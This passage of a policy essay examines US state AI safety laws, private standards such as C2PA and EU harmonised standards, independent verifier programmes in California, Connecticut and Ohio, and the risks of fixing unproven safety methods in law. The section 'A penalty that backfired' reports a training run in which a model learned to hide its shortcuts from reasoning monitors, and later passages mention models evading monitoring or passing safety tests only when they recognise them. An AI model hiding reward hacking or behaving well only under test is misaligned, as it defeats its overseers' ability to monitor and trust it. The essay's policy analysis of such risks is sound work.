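Khan also worries about who would design the tests. Under the plan, CAISI would develop its measurements with AI developers, partly from data the developers supply. Some of this is unavoidable because the companies have much of the expertise. But a company that helps choose the measure of dangerous progress can influence the law long after Congress has written it. Khan recommends publishing the methods, having independent researchers validate them and leaving the final wording to CAISI. She also suggests that government staff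 might do the assessments themselves, since there are only about five leading developers.

### One company's method or an industry norm

The state laws look more like an industry norm than one company's method. Several competing developers had safety frameworks before California required one, and SB 53 lets each of them keep its own tests. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, wants Congress to build on the same three laws. CSIS found that states still disagree on key definitions and on scope, which would be surprising if they had all copied a single company's template.

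One opposing argument is that competitors may have adopted some of Anthropic's ideas to attract staff, which isn't evidence that the ideas prevent catastrophes. Amodei describes a deliberate strategy, the "Race to the Top", for getting competitors to copy Anthropic's practices. He asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

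Brian Merchant objects to company-written rules of any kind. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), he rejects as a "bad joke" the generous reading that Anthropic's bill would empower the government to prevent the worst cases. Khan's criticism of OpenAI's plan is more specific. By defining safety as the prevention of catastrophes, the plan leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which impose continuing costs on companies that sell AI products. Anthropic's June plan is similarly narrow, though it would leave states free to regulate other harms. Such a definition can suit every large developer without favouring any one.

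Another concern is the effect on newcomers, although both companies' plans are meant to spare small firms. Anthropic's sets the threshold at hundreds of millions of dollars. A start-up would therefore face no new duties until it had become a large business. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a growing company reaches as it enters the top tier. Their cost would matter most if it were more than a new entrant could afford, but OpenAI's plan does not specify the threshold or who would pay.

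On balance, the state laws don't write one company's method into law. Anthropic's leaked draft doesn't either, although the company stood to gain from the draft's limits on government power. Any developer could comply by hiring any evaluator, so the draft favours developers over regulators more than it favours Anthropic over OpenAI.

The next proposals may be closer to one company's method. In November 2026 Amodei outlined five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Anthropic has taken first steps towards following them. It committed on its own to embedding evaluators, while a White House accord has encouraged other companies to take similar steps. If Congress required embedded evaluators before other developers had tried them, Anthropic would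 have a head start, and legislators would have only one company's experience to learn from.

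## Private standards and private verifiers with legal force

Legislators who want outside checks on AI often lack the expertise to write the tests. A law can delegate that work by giving legal weight to a private standard, or by letting approved private organisations judge whether a system is safe. Delegation keeps technical details out of the statute, where they would soon go out of date. It also lets private bodies decide part of what the law requires.

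### What C2PA records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a technical standard for recording where an image, video or audio file came from. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in 2021, and Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon later joined its steering committee. Adobe also leads a separate campaign to get publishers and camera makers to use the standard.

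Suppose someone makes a picture of a flooded street with an image generator. The generator attaches a record, called a manifest, which can include the generator's name, the date and a note that AI made the picture. It also calculates a short code from the picture's data and signs the record with a digital certificate. If someone later repaints the street without updating the record, the code no longer matches and other software can flag the change. But the signature can't show whether a picture is misleading, because a camera could sign a genuine photograph of a staged flood.

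### How California refers to the standard

Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required the makers of generative AI systems to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio those systems produce, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A 2025 amendment, AB 853, extends the law to large online platforms from 2027 and camera makers from 2028. The law doesn't name C2PA, but platforms must look for origin data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, show it to users and avoid knowingly removing it. Camera makers must offer buyers the option of embedding such data.

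C2PA is the obvious specification to use because many of the largest technology companies already belong to the coalition. Another standard could qualify if enough companies adopted it. Because the wording is open, C2PA's members may also change what platforms have to do by revising their specification, without a vote in California's legislature.

The main alternative is a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, which hides a signal in the picture itself. A generator could use one for its hidden disclosure. But the platforms' duty does not seem to cover a company's private watermark that no standards body has adopted, so the amendment favours shared standards over proprietary methods on the sites where many people see pictures.

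C2PA's licensing terms avoid the worst problem with standard-essential patents, because anyone may use the specification and the coalition's members license their essential patents without royalties. But a company that wants other software to trust its signatures still needs a certificate from an approved issuer, and C2PA runs the programme that decides which products qualify. If the standard ever gave the coalition's members an unfair advantage, that programme would be a likely source.

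The bigger weakness is that the record often disappears when people share a file. A screenshot creates a new picture with no manifest, and many platforms discard attached data when they compress an upload. In October 2025 the Washington Post posted an AI-made video with C2PA data on eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign of where it came from, in a notice in the video's description. The test used only one video, but several of the companies that failed it had publicly backed the standard.

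California's amendment partly addresses this problem by barring platforms from stripping the data, but it doesn't help with screenshots. C2PA lets companies pair the manifest with a watermark, so software can find the manifest again after someone removes it. This should help with ordinary sharing but will do less against a forger who uses a generator that never attached a manifest.

### Harmonised standards in the EU

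The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives private standards a more formal role. High-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must meet broad duties under the Act, including having an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn these duties into detailed "harmonised standards". Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system following it meets the duties it covers, unless evidence shows otherwise.

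A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance in some other way, but this is riskier and can cost more. Under the Act as adopted, a maker of biometric identification software could assess its own product if it had fully applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise it needed an outside assessor. A company whose existing practices match the standard therefore saves money, which gives it a good reason to have its engineers join the committee that drafts the standard.

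That committee is JTC 21, whose experts join through national standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Far fewer came from civil society groups. A small charity may struggle to send anyone to the meetings, which a large company can pay an engineer to attend for years.

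The standards bodies reply that their committees work by consensus and are open to all interested parties, including consumer groups and trade unions. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, so a company has no vote of its own, even if it has ten experts on the committee. These rules limit any single company's influence, but they do less to prevent an outcome that suits the industry as a whole. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC also weakened the safeguard of a final vote by agreeing to let some delayed AI standards skip it.

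Critics also object that the committee has to answer political questions. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified men and 14 per cent of qualified women. An engineer can measure the gap, but whether the law should tolerate it is a political judgement. If the standard sets a limit, a private committee has made that judgement for the whole EU. If the standard only requires companies to choose and document their own limits, it resembles the self-assessment in Workday's template.

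The EU keeps some public control over standards. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and it can write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver an adequate one. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards, which standards bodies normally sell. American states that delegate to private verifiers need similar controls, because a verifier decides whether a particular company has passed.

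### Fathom's first bill in California

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who became a policy fellow at Fathom, helped devise the nonprofit's plan for voluntary outside testing, according to Axios. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said the plan could become a national system even without a federal law.

The idea first appeared in SB 813, a California bill by Senator Jerry McNerney. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version. An organisation that wanted to certify AI systems would send the attorney general a plan for auditing them and reducing risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The attorney general would judge the plan and the applicant's independence from the AI industry, but could not change the plan. Each applicant would audit its own independence. The attorney general would also have to approve at least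 one organisation, and opponents read this as applying even if no applicant was good enough.

In return, developers and users of certified systems would get what the committee called "near total immunity" from claims for injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in its certified self-driving cars and sends them out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable.

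The committee feared that this would discourage companies from looking for danger. A company that found a fault and ignored it might seem to have caused harm on purpose, while one that never looked would keep its protection. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, arguing that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a traditional agency. Trial lawyers answered that courts already consider whether a company followed good industry standards, so a sound certificate would help a careful developer even without immunity. This objection is strong because the bill could have kept the expert standards without granting immunity.

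The bill also came close to creating a role for its own sponsor, Fathom, which told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify. Three advocacy groups that opposed the bill wrote that it wasn't clear whether anyone "other than perhaps the sponsor" could meet the requirements, though they had not surveyed possible applicants. The criteria were general, such as expertise and independence, and included nothing like the patent clause in the Kansas gun-detection bill. Still, if few organisations had qualified, Fathom would have had unusual influence over which safety methods earned immunity.

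McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. He also accepted conflict-of-interest rules covering verifiers' boards, donors and income from certification. The bill did not pass that year.

### What California enacted in 2026

SB 813 returned in 2026, again sponsored by Fathom. One version would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of safety standards, a legal minimum and an advanced tier. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The legislature dropped the commission before passing the bill.

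Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September, along with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. The bill text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to publish by January 2028 the criteria for becoming an independent verification organisation (IVO). Newsom has since ordered a faster timetable, according to Fathom's *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI*.

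The law offers companies much less protection than Fathom's first bill did. No company has to hire an IVO, and in a lawsuit an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". In the self-driving example, the company could tell the jury that its software had passed an audit, and the family could respond that the company had ignored the faults. This is close to what the trial lawyers wanted in 2025.

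Legislators also changed what an audit covers. An earlier draft defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and security. The final law defines it as a review of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. A chatbot company might have a written crisis protocol, trained staff and good records while its chatbot mishandles one suicidal message in five. A thorough auditor would test the chatbot too, and an IVO must show that it can assess a system's risks. But the narrower definition makes it easier to sell an audit that mostly examines paperwork.

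AI companies will have a say in the details, because the agency must set up working groups that include engineers from competing companies as well as AI safety experts. Including competitors makes it harder for one company to get its own method adopted, though it may not stop the companies from agreeing on a test they can all pass easily.

### Connecticut, Virginia and Ohio

In Virginia, a substitute text prepared for a Senate committee, Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), would have put rules for verification organisations into the state code. The enacted version only orders a legislative commission to study whether such a system is feasible. The legislature gave the commission $25,000 and a deadline of 1 November 2026 for its report, according to BillTrack50. Fathom (2026) said the study bill passed 40–0 in one chamber and 84–14 in the other. Those votes are weak evidence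 of support for verification itself, because a legislator with doubts could easily vote to study it.

Connecticut chose a pilot program, championed by Senator James Maroney, who had earlier received Workday's template. Under section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which takes effect in October 2027, the Department of Consumer Protection will approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how it will measure the result. If someone sues a company over an injury or property damage from a risk the verifier checked, the company can use its verification as evidence. It can't do so against the attorney general or a state agency, or if it acted recklessly or misled the verifier.

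Connecticut's pilot ends in March 2031 unless legislators extend it. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, with help from a policy institute at the University of Connecticut. That is only 15 months after the start, which may be enough time to see whether companies take part and whether verifiers follow their own plans, but is probably too short to show whether verification prevents rare injuries.

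Ohio's bill is the closest to Fathom's original idea. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, introduced in December 2025, would have the attorney general license verifiers. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* hearing record shows that Fathom testified for the bill in March 2026. If a verified system injured someone through a risk the verifier was licensed to check, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable, and ordinary carelessness alone would not overcome that presumption. The injured person would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant had acted recklessly, misled the verifier, broken a condition of the verification or done something similar, and that this had caused the injury.

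### Who approves, pays and removes a verifier

The table compares these measures with the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill that would make verification compulsory for the largest AI developers.

| Measure | Who approves verifiers | Rule on payment | Who can remove them | Legal benefit for the verified company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bill, March 2025 | Attorney general | None stated | Attorney general | Immunity unless misconduct was intentional |
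| California law, 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Client may pay market rates, whatever the result | The same agency | Audit counts as evidence |
| Connecticut pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | None stated | Its commissioner | Evidence in some private lawsuits |
| Ohio bill | Attorney general | Left to conflict-of-interest rules | Attorney general | Presumption against liability |
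| New York bill | A state office, compulsory from 2029 | Developer hires the verifier; pay can't depend on the result | The same office | None, because verification is a duty |

The Ohio bill looks toughest on removing verifiers. The attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it verified caused material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, unless the public interest justified giving the verifier a chance to fix the problem. An attorney general might hesitate to close the only verifier in the state, since dozens of companies could depend on its certificates. A Connecticut commissioner may remove a verifier after such a harm only if the harm reflects a material deficiency in the verifier's methods. That seems fairer to a good verifier that was unlucky, but it requires officials who can tell whether the methods were at fault.

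California's law lists grounds for removing a verifier, including conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. Unlike the 2025 bill, it doesn't list harm caused by a system the verifier had passed. The agency could still treat such harm as a reason to question the verifier's competence.

Verifiers will also need to update their tests as AI changes. Ohio would let a verifier change its methods as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to reject the change. A verifier could add a test for a new danger within days, but it could also drop a demanding test just as quickly and approve clients under the weaker rules for months before the attorney general rejected the change.

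### How competition for clients weakens a check

In 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom" among verifiers. One could start in Connecticut's pilot, because each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. Suppose one verifier accepts a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice at most once in 10,000 conversations, and another accepts one failure in 1,000. A chatbot that fails once in 2,000 conversations would fail the first verifier's test but pass the second's. If ten developers had chatbots like this and each would pay $200,000 for a review, the stricter verifier would lose $2 million of business to the other.

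Banning payment that depends on the result, as California and the New York bill do, wouldn't change this outcome, because developers would choose the verifier whose published standard they could meet. The department could prevent the problem by refusing to approve the weaker standard, but then its own staff would have to decide what level of risk is acceptable. States turned to verifiers partly because they lack the expertise to make that decision.

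A verifier might sell other services to the companies it checks. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. California's law requires a verifier to manage its conflicts of interest and to keep financial relationships from affecting its judgement. It doesn't expressly forbid a verifier to advise a developer on safety and then audit the result.

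### Who could sell verification

Fathom launched with $25 million, according to Fathom (2024). Cause IQ, which compiles nonprofits' tax filings, lists $12.1 million in revenue and $5.8 million in expenses for 2024. Fathom says its money comes from philanthropists but doesn't name them in that statement, so legislators who want to know whether any donor has invested in a verification company would have to ask.

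In 2025 Fathom hoped to become a verifier. That role could have brought it income and influence, so it had an interest in how the state would choose verifiers. The public record of these bills doesn't show Fathom selling verification or applying to do so under the new laws, and that record isn't evidence of a commercial motive.

Some of Fathom's allies have a more direct interest. Eticas, which Fathom lists as a partner, has provided outside checks on AI since 2012 and formally supported SB 813 in 2026. Demand for its work would probably grow if courts gave weight to audits. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded another partner, the nonprofit AVERI, to campaign for outside audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported his argument that AI companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

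Accounting firms may gain the most from California's final wording. In July 2026 McNerney accepted amendments that gave an accountant a seat on the planned commission and added internal controls to the definition of the minimum standard. The final law dropped the commission but kept the focus on internal controls, which accountants already review for their clients. It also requires the agency to align its criteria with existing auditing standards where practicable. The committee's analysis attributes the amendments to "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholders, so it doesn't show that accounting firms wrote the changes. The focus on accounting is also reasonable, because accountants already have professional rules on independence, which AI auditors mostly lack.

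None of these measures reserves the work for one organisation. Connecticut's limit of five verifiers comes closest to restricting the market, though it is reasonable for a pilot that a small department has to supervise. The limit would matter more if legislators made the programme permanent, because the first five would have years of experience and client relationships that later applicants lacked.

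### Underwriters Laboratories and the rating agencies

Supporters argue that private verification already works in other fields. Fathom says its approach follows models that have proved effective in financial auditing and product safety certification. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the best-known American product certifier, has tested electrical goods since the 1890s. Manufacturers pay UL to test their products, so a check can still be reliable when the company under review pays for it.

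But UL had advantages that AI verifiers lack. Its early work was backed by fire insurers, who lost money when it passed products that caused fires. A laboratory can also overload a toaster until it burns and expect the same result from another toaster of the same design. If UL passes a dangerous design, house fires will eventually reveal the mistake. An AI model can behave differently after an update, and a verifier that tests whether a model will help with biological weapons may never learn whether its test worked.

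Credit-rating agencies are a more worrying comparison. They grade the risk that a borrower won't repay, and the company selling the debt usually chooses and pays the agency. American regulators began officially recognising certain agencies in 1975 and wrote their ratings into financial rules, so sellers needed good ratings to reach many buyers. Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83 per cent of them, according to the federal commission that investigated the financial crisis.

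The agencies' mistakes came partly from being paid by clients, but also from poor models and the false assumption that house prices wouldn't fall across the whole country. Official recognition made those mistakes more damaging, because a rating that satisfies a legal rule is worth buying even if the buyer doubts its accuracy. The Ohio bill has the same weakness, because a developer would get the presumption against liability whether its verifier was strict or lenient. California's law carries less of this risk, because a jury can give a lenient audit little weight.

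An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a way to reduce the conflict of interest. Factories there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. Auditors in that group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

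The researchers made these changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much random assignment would have achieved without the rechecks. Pollution is also easier to measure a second time than the risk of an AI catastrophe. Still, a state could assign verifiers to AI developers and pay the verifiers from a common fund. Anthropic's June plan suggested pooled or government funding for evaluators. California, Connecticut and the Ohio bill all let the company being verified choose its verifier.

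## Whether the law should fix a method before it is proven

Instead of leaving the tests to private verifiers, a legislature could choose a safety method itself, or wait until researchers know more. The argument against choosing early has five steps:

1. Nobody yet knows whether the method prevents harm.
2. The evidence will improve.
3. Law changes more slowly than AI does.
4. A mandate draws money and engineers towards the required method and away from others.
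5. A design mandate passed now may therefore keep a worse method in use after a better one exists.

Every step is open to challenge, and the case for waiting for proof is weaker than the case for keeping a mandate easy to change.

### A penalty that backfired

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search that text for signs of cheating, such as rigging a test instead of fixing the code. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

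Suppose a state had already required developers to penalise any reasoning about cheating, a rule that would have sounded sensible. A company could have reported the 61 per cent fall to the regulator as a success, even though its model had become harder to monitor, and the law would have required it to keep applying the penalty. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This was one accidental run at one company, so a carefully designed penalty might do better, but current evidence does not justify requiring one.

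Uncertainty alone is still a poor reason to do nothing. People get hurt while researchers work, as supporters of the SawStop rule argued about table saws, and a 40 per cent chance of preventing injuries may be well worth taking. The decision also depends heavily on what happens if the method fails. A useless crisis message wastes a little screen space, but a penalty that teaches a model to hide its cheating leaves the public worse off than having no rule.

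### Whether better evidence will arrive

Outsiders know about the Gemini result because Google published it, and companies also hold much of the other evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the supporting evidence to avoid helping competitors. Publishing that evidence might not have settled much, because a lot of it had several plausible interpretations.

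Measurement can also get worse over time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Older tests become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a well-known question set, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 per cent, and the test can no longer separate the best models.

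A legislature that waits for proof may wait indefinitely. A mandate could speed up learning if it made companies report their results. But a mandate that covers every company from the first day leaves no comparison group. If every chatbot uses the same crisis filter, researchers can't easily tell whether the filter or something else caused a fall in suicides.

### How quickly a legal threshold ages

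California's SB 53 covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer, including some that advanced the state of the art. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms.

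The weakness was foreseeable before California enacted its threshold in 2025. In January of that year, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were largely assuming that models become more capable with bigger runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point. McCandlish said the lower threshold in the company's June plan might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company thinks its training is more efficient. This makes the proposal more credible, since it would add to Anthropic's own duties.

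Legislators can easily amend a number in a statute if they find the time. Slow lawmaking is also a reason to start early. A legislature that needs a year to replace a failed rule will probably need at least a year to pass the first one, so if it waits for proof, it can't require the method right away.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, shows how a worse technology can win. Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because makers learn from experience and other companies build compatible products. In one of Arthur's examples, a technology gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, and the payoff rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. A rival technology's payoff starts at 4 but rises by 3 with every ten adoptions.

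The first adopter sensibly chooses a payoff of 10 over one of 4, and later adopters have even more reason to do the same. After 50 adoptions, the rival's payoff would have been 19, compared with only 15 for the leader. But the rival never gets that many adoptions, because someone would have to go first and accept a payoff of 4.

A mandate can create this kind of lead in a day. If a state required every school to use one company's gun detector, that company would collect footage from thousands of cameras and use it to improve its software. Investors would have little reason to fund a competing detector that schools couldn't use to comply.

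Other economists doubt that markets often get stuck in this way. The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard, but in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the evidence for a better layout was weak. They added that the owner of a much better product can profit by persuading people to switch, for instance with discounts or free training. This is a good reply about keyboards, but under a design mandate, a school that switched to the better detector would be breaking the law. The detector's maker would have to persuade a legislature before it could win any customers.

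### Five years with two methods

An invented example shows how these considerations trade off. Method A is ready now. There is a 0.4 probability that it prevents 50 harms a year and a 0.6 probability that it prevents none, and two years of trials or use will show which. Method B prevents 40 harms a year but won't be ready until the start of the third year. (If B were ready now, requiring it at once would prevent 200 harms in five years and beat every policy below.)

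| Policy | Harms prevented if A works | Harms prevented if A fails | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require A for all five years | 250 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait two years, then require the better method | 150 | 120 | 132 |
| Require A now and replace it with B if it fails | 250 | 120 | 172 |

The expected total weights each outcome by its probability. For waiting, that is 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 120 = 132.

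Waiting beats a fixed mandate here only because A will probably fail. If *p* is the probability that A works, fixing A prevents an expected 250*p* harms and waiting prevents 150*p* + 120(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 120 + 30*p*. Fixing A is therefore better when *p* exceeds about 0.55. Legislators who are 60 per cent confident in A should require it without waiting for proof, even if they could never change the rule, because requiring it prevents 150 expected harms and waiting prevents 138.

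However, at any probability *p* below 1, a revisable mandate prevents 120(1 − *p*) more expected harms over the five years than a fixed one. A fixed rule can make up this gap only if companies prevent more harm when they know the rule will last. They might install A more carefully, for example, or train more staff to use it. At a probability of 0.4, the gap is 72 harms. To close it, A would need to prevent 86 harms a year if it works, instead of 50, which is hard to believe. At 0.9, the gap is only 12 harms, and A would need to prevent about 53 a year. Certainty is therefore a reasonable defence of a fixed rule when the method is already close to proven.

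The revisable mandate has weaknesses of its own:

- **Legislators may not revise it.** A's vendor would lobby to keep the mandate, and B's developer might run out of money before the third year. If A fails, the chance that B actually replaces it must be above 44 per cent for the revisable mandate to beat waiting.
- **They may revise it late.** If B takes a year longer to replace A, the expected total falls from 172 to 148. But if a legislature that waited also needs an extra year to pass its first rule, its total falls from 132 to 88, which is worse than fixing A.
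- **A may do damage.** If a failed A caused more than about 33 extra harms a year until the state replaced it, waiting would be the best of the three policies. A penalty that hides a model's cheating could belong in this category.

The numbers also depend on someone being able to count harms. This is realistic for table saw injuries, but nobody has figures for AI catastrophes.

### Rules that an inspector can check

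Design mandates are easier to check than laws that require a result. An inspector can see within minutes whether a school has the required detector or a chatbot displays a crisis line. Checking whether a product achieves a required result takes much longer, and the company's own specialists may dispute the finding.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese observed in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) that performance standards are widely praised, but the case for them remains largely theoretical because researchers have produced little evidence about their results. Companies can also cheat on the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software recognised the test and turned the pollution controls fully on, but the cars polluted far more on the road. An AI model that behaved well only when it recognised a safety test would defeat a performance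 standard in the same way.

Writing a rule that is both precise and hard to evade is difficult even for people who want strict limits. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define which computing work a law should restrict to slow AI progress. They wanted a definition that companies couldn't evade by relabelling their work and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both aims but would also restrict the company's safety research, so they proposed a more complicated definition and accepted that it would restrict some harmless work.

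Concrete rules are easier to enforce, which is a strong reason to prefer them once a method works. If the method is unproven, enforcement may only ensure that every company does something useless. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and David Lazer described another option, making companies study their own risks and write plans to control them. They thought it suited industries in which companies differ widely and regulators can't easily measure results. SB 53 takes roughly this approach to AI developers, but the drawback is that a company can write itself an easy plan.

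### Perplexity as a limit on AI

The industry is far from agreeing on a measure, as an exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic shows. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use perplexity to help set common limits on their models. The companies would voluntarily commit not to pass each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Neither the proposal nor Anthropic's reply is a law.

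Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called pretraining loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra calling it "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

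OpenAI's leaders then endorsed the measure in *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the leaders did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A legislature would have to settle all three before it could enforce anything.

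Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The table's figures for OpenAI's models come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of a public index.

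| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule that banned any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also argued that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A cap on pretraining would also push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

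These are strong objections to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements. The two companies therefore disagree less about whether to track perplexity than about what else to track. Kaplan would add a score for the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also lists oversight and AI's share of research, but its third item is how the company divides its computing power. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise wants monitoring and AI-led research to get at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

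Even if everyone accepted a limit on loss, the law would need a common test. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so a score of 0.89 at OpenAI can't be compared with 0.89 at Anthropic. Without a common test, both companies would also be measuring their own compliance, and outsiders can't recalculate scores on Anthropic's internal index.

If Congress had set a perplexity limit by statute in November, with as little room for agencies to update it as Anthropic's leaked draft allowed, only another act of Congress could have corrected it after Kaplan's reply. Requiring companies to report loss and the other measures confidentially to a regulator would be much less risky. Officials would have several years of comparable figures before they had to choose a limit, and a company would gain little by making its loss look worse if no limit depended on it.

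## How legislators can recognise a vendor's draft

Before legislators require a safety method, they need to know whether the company that sells it also chose the bill's wording. This means establishing that someone copied the text, that a vendor wrote it, and that the vendor gains from it. Software can find copied text by comparing documents. Proving authorship usually takes an email, a dated draft or an admission. Showing that the vendor gains requires comparing the clause with what each company sells and what each would have to change to comply.

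The Illinois bill of 2024 shared wording with Workday's template and would have regulated the company's software, but neither fact shows that Workday gave Illinois the text.

### How the ACLU and Brown University searched for copies

In their January 2026 study for the ACLU and Brown University, Pham and colleagues compared their 1,804 bills with three templates: Workday's, ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* and the one from the Lawyers' Committee. They worked in five steps:

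1. They collected the latest version of each bill that dealt with AI in more than a passing way, and left out about 89 budget bills.
2. They shortened the 245 bills that ran to more than 5,000 words, keeping the opening and the passages around terms such as "artificial intelligence". On average, 23 per cent of the text of these bills remained.
3. They split the documents into sentences and ignored any with fewer than ten words.
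4. For each sentence in a template, software looked for the closest passage in each bill and scored the match from 0 to 100.
5. They called a bill "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80 or more.

| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the matching bills appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York, Washington |
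| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | California, Illinois, New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Washington |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas, Utah |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills closely matched any of the three templates. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may have contributed to the fall in Workday matches. The 2025 figures cover less than four months, but matches with the Lawyers' Committee template rose in the same period, so the early cut-off probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

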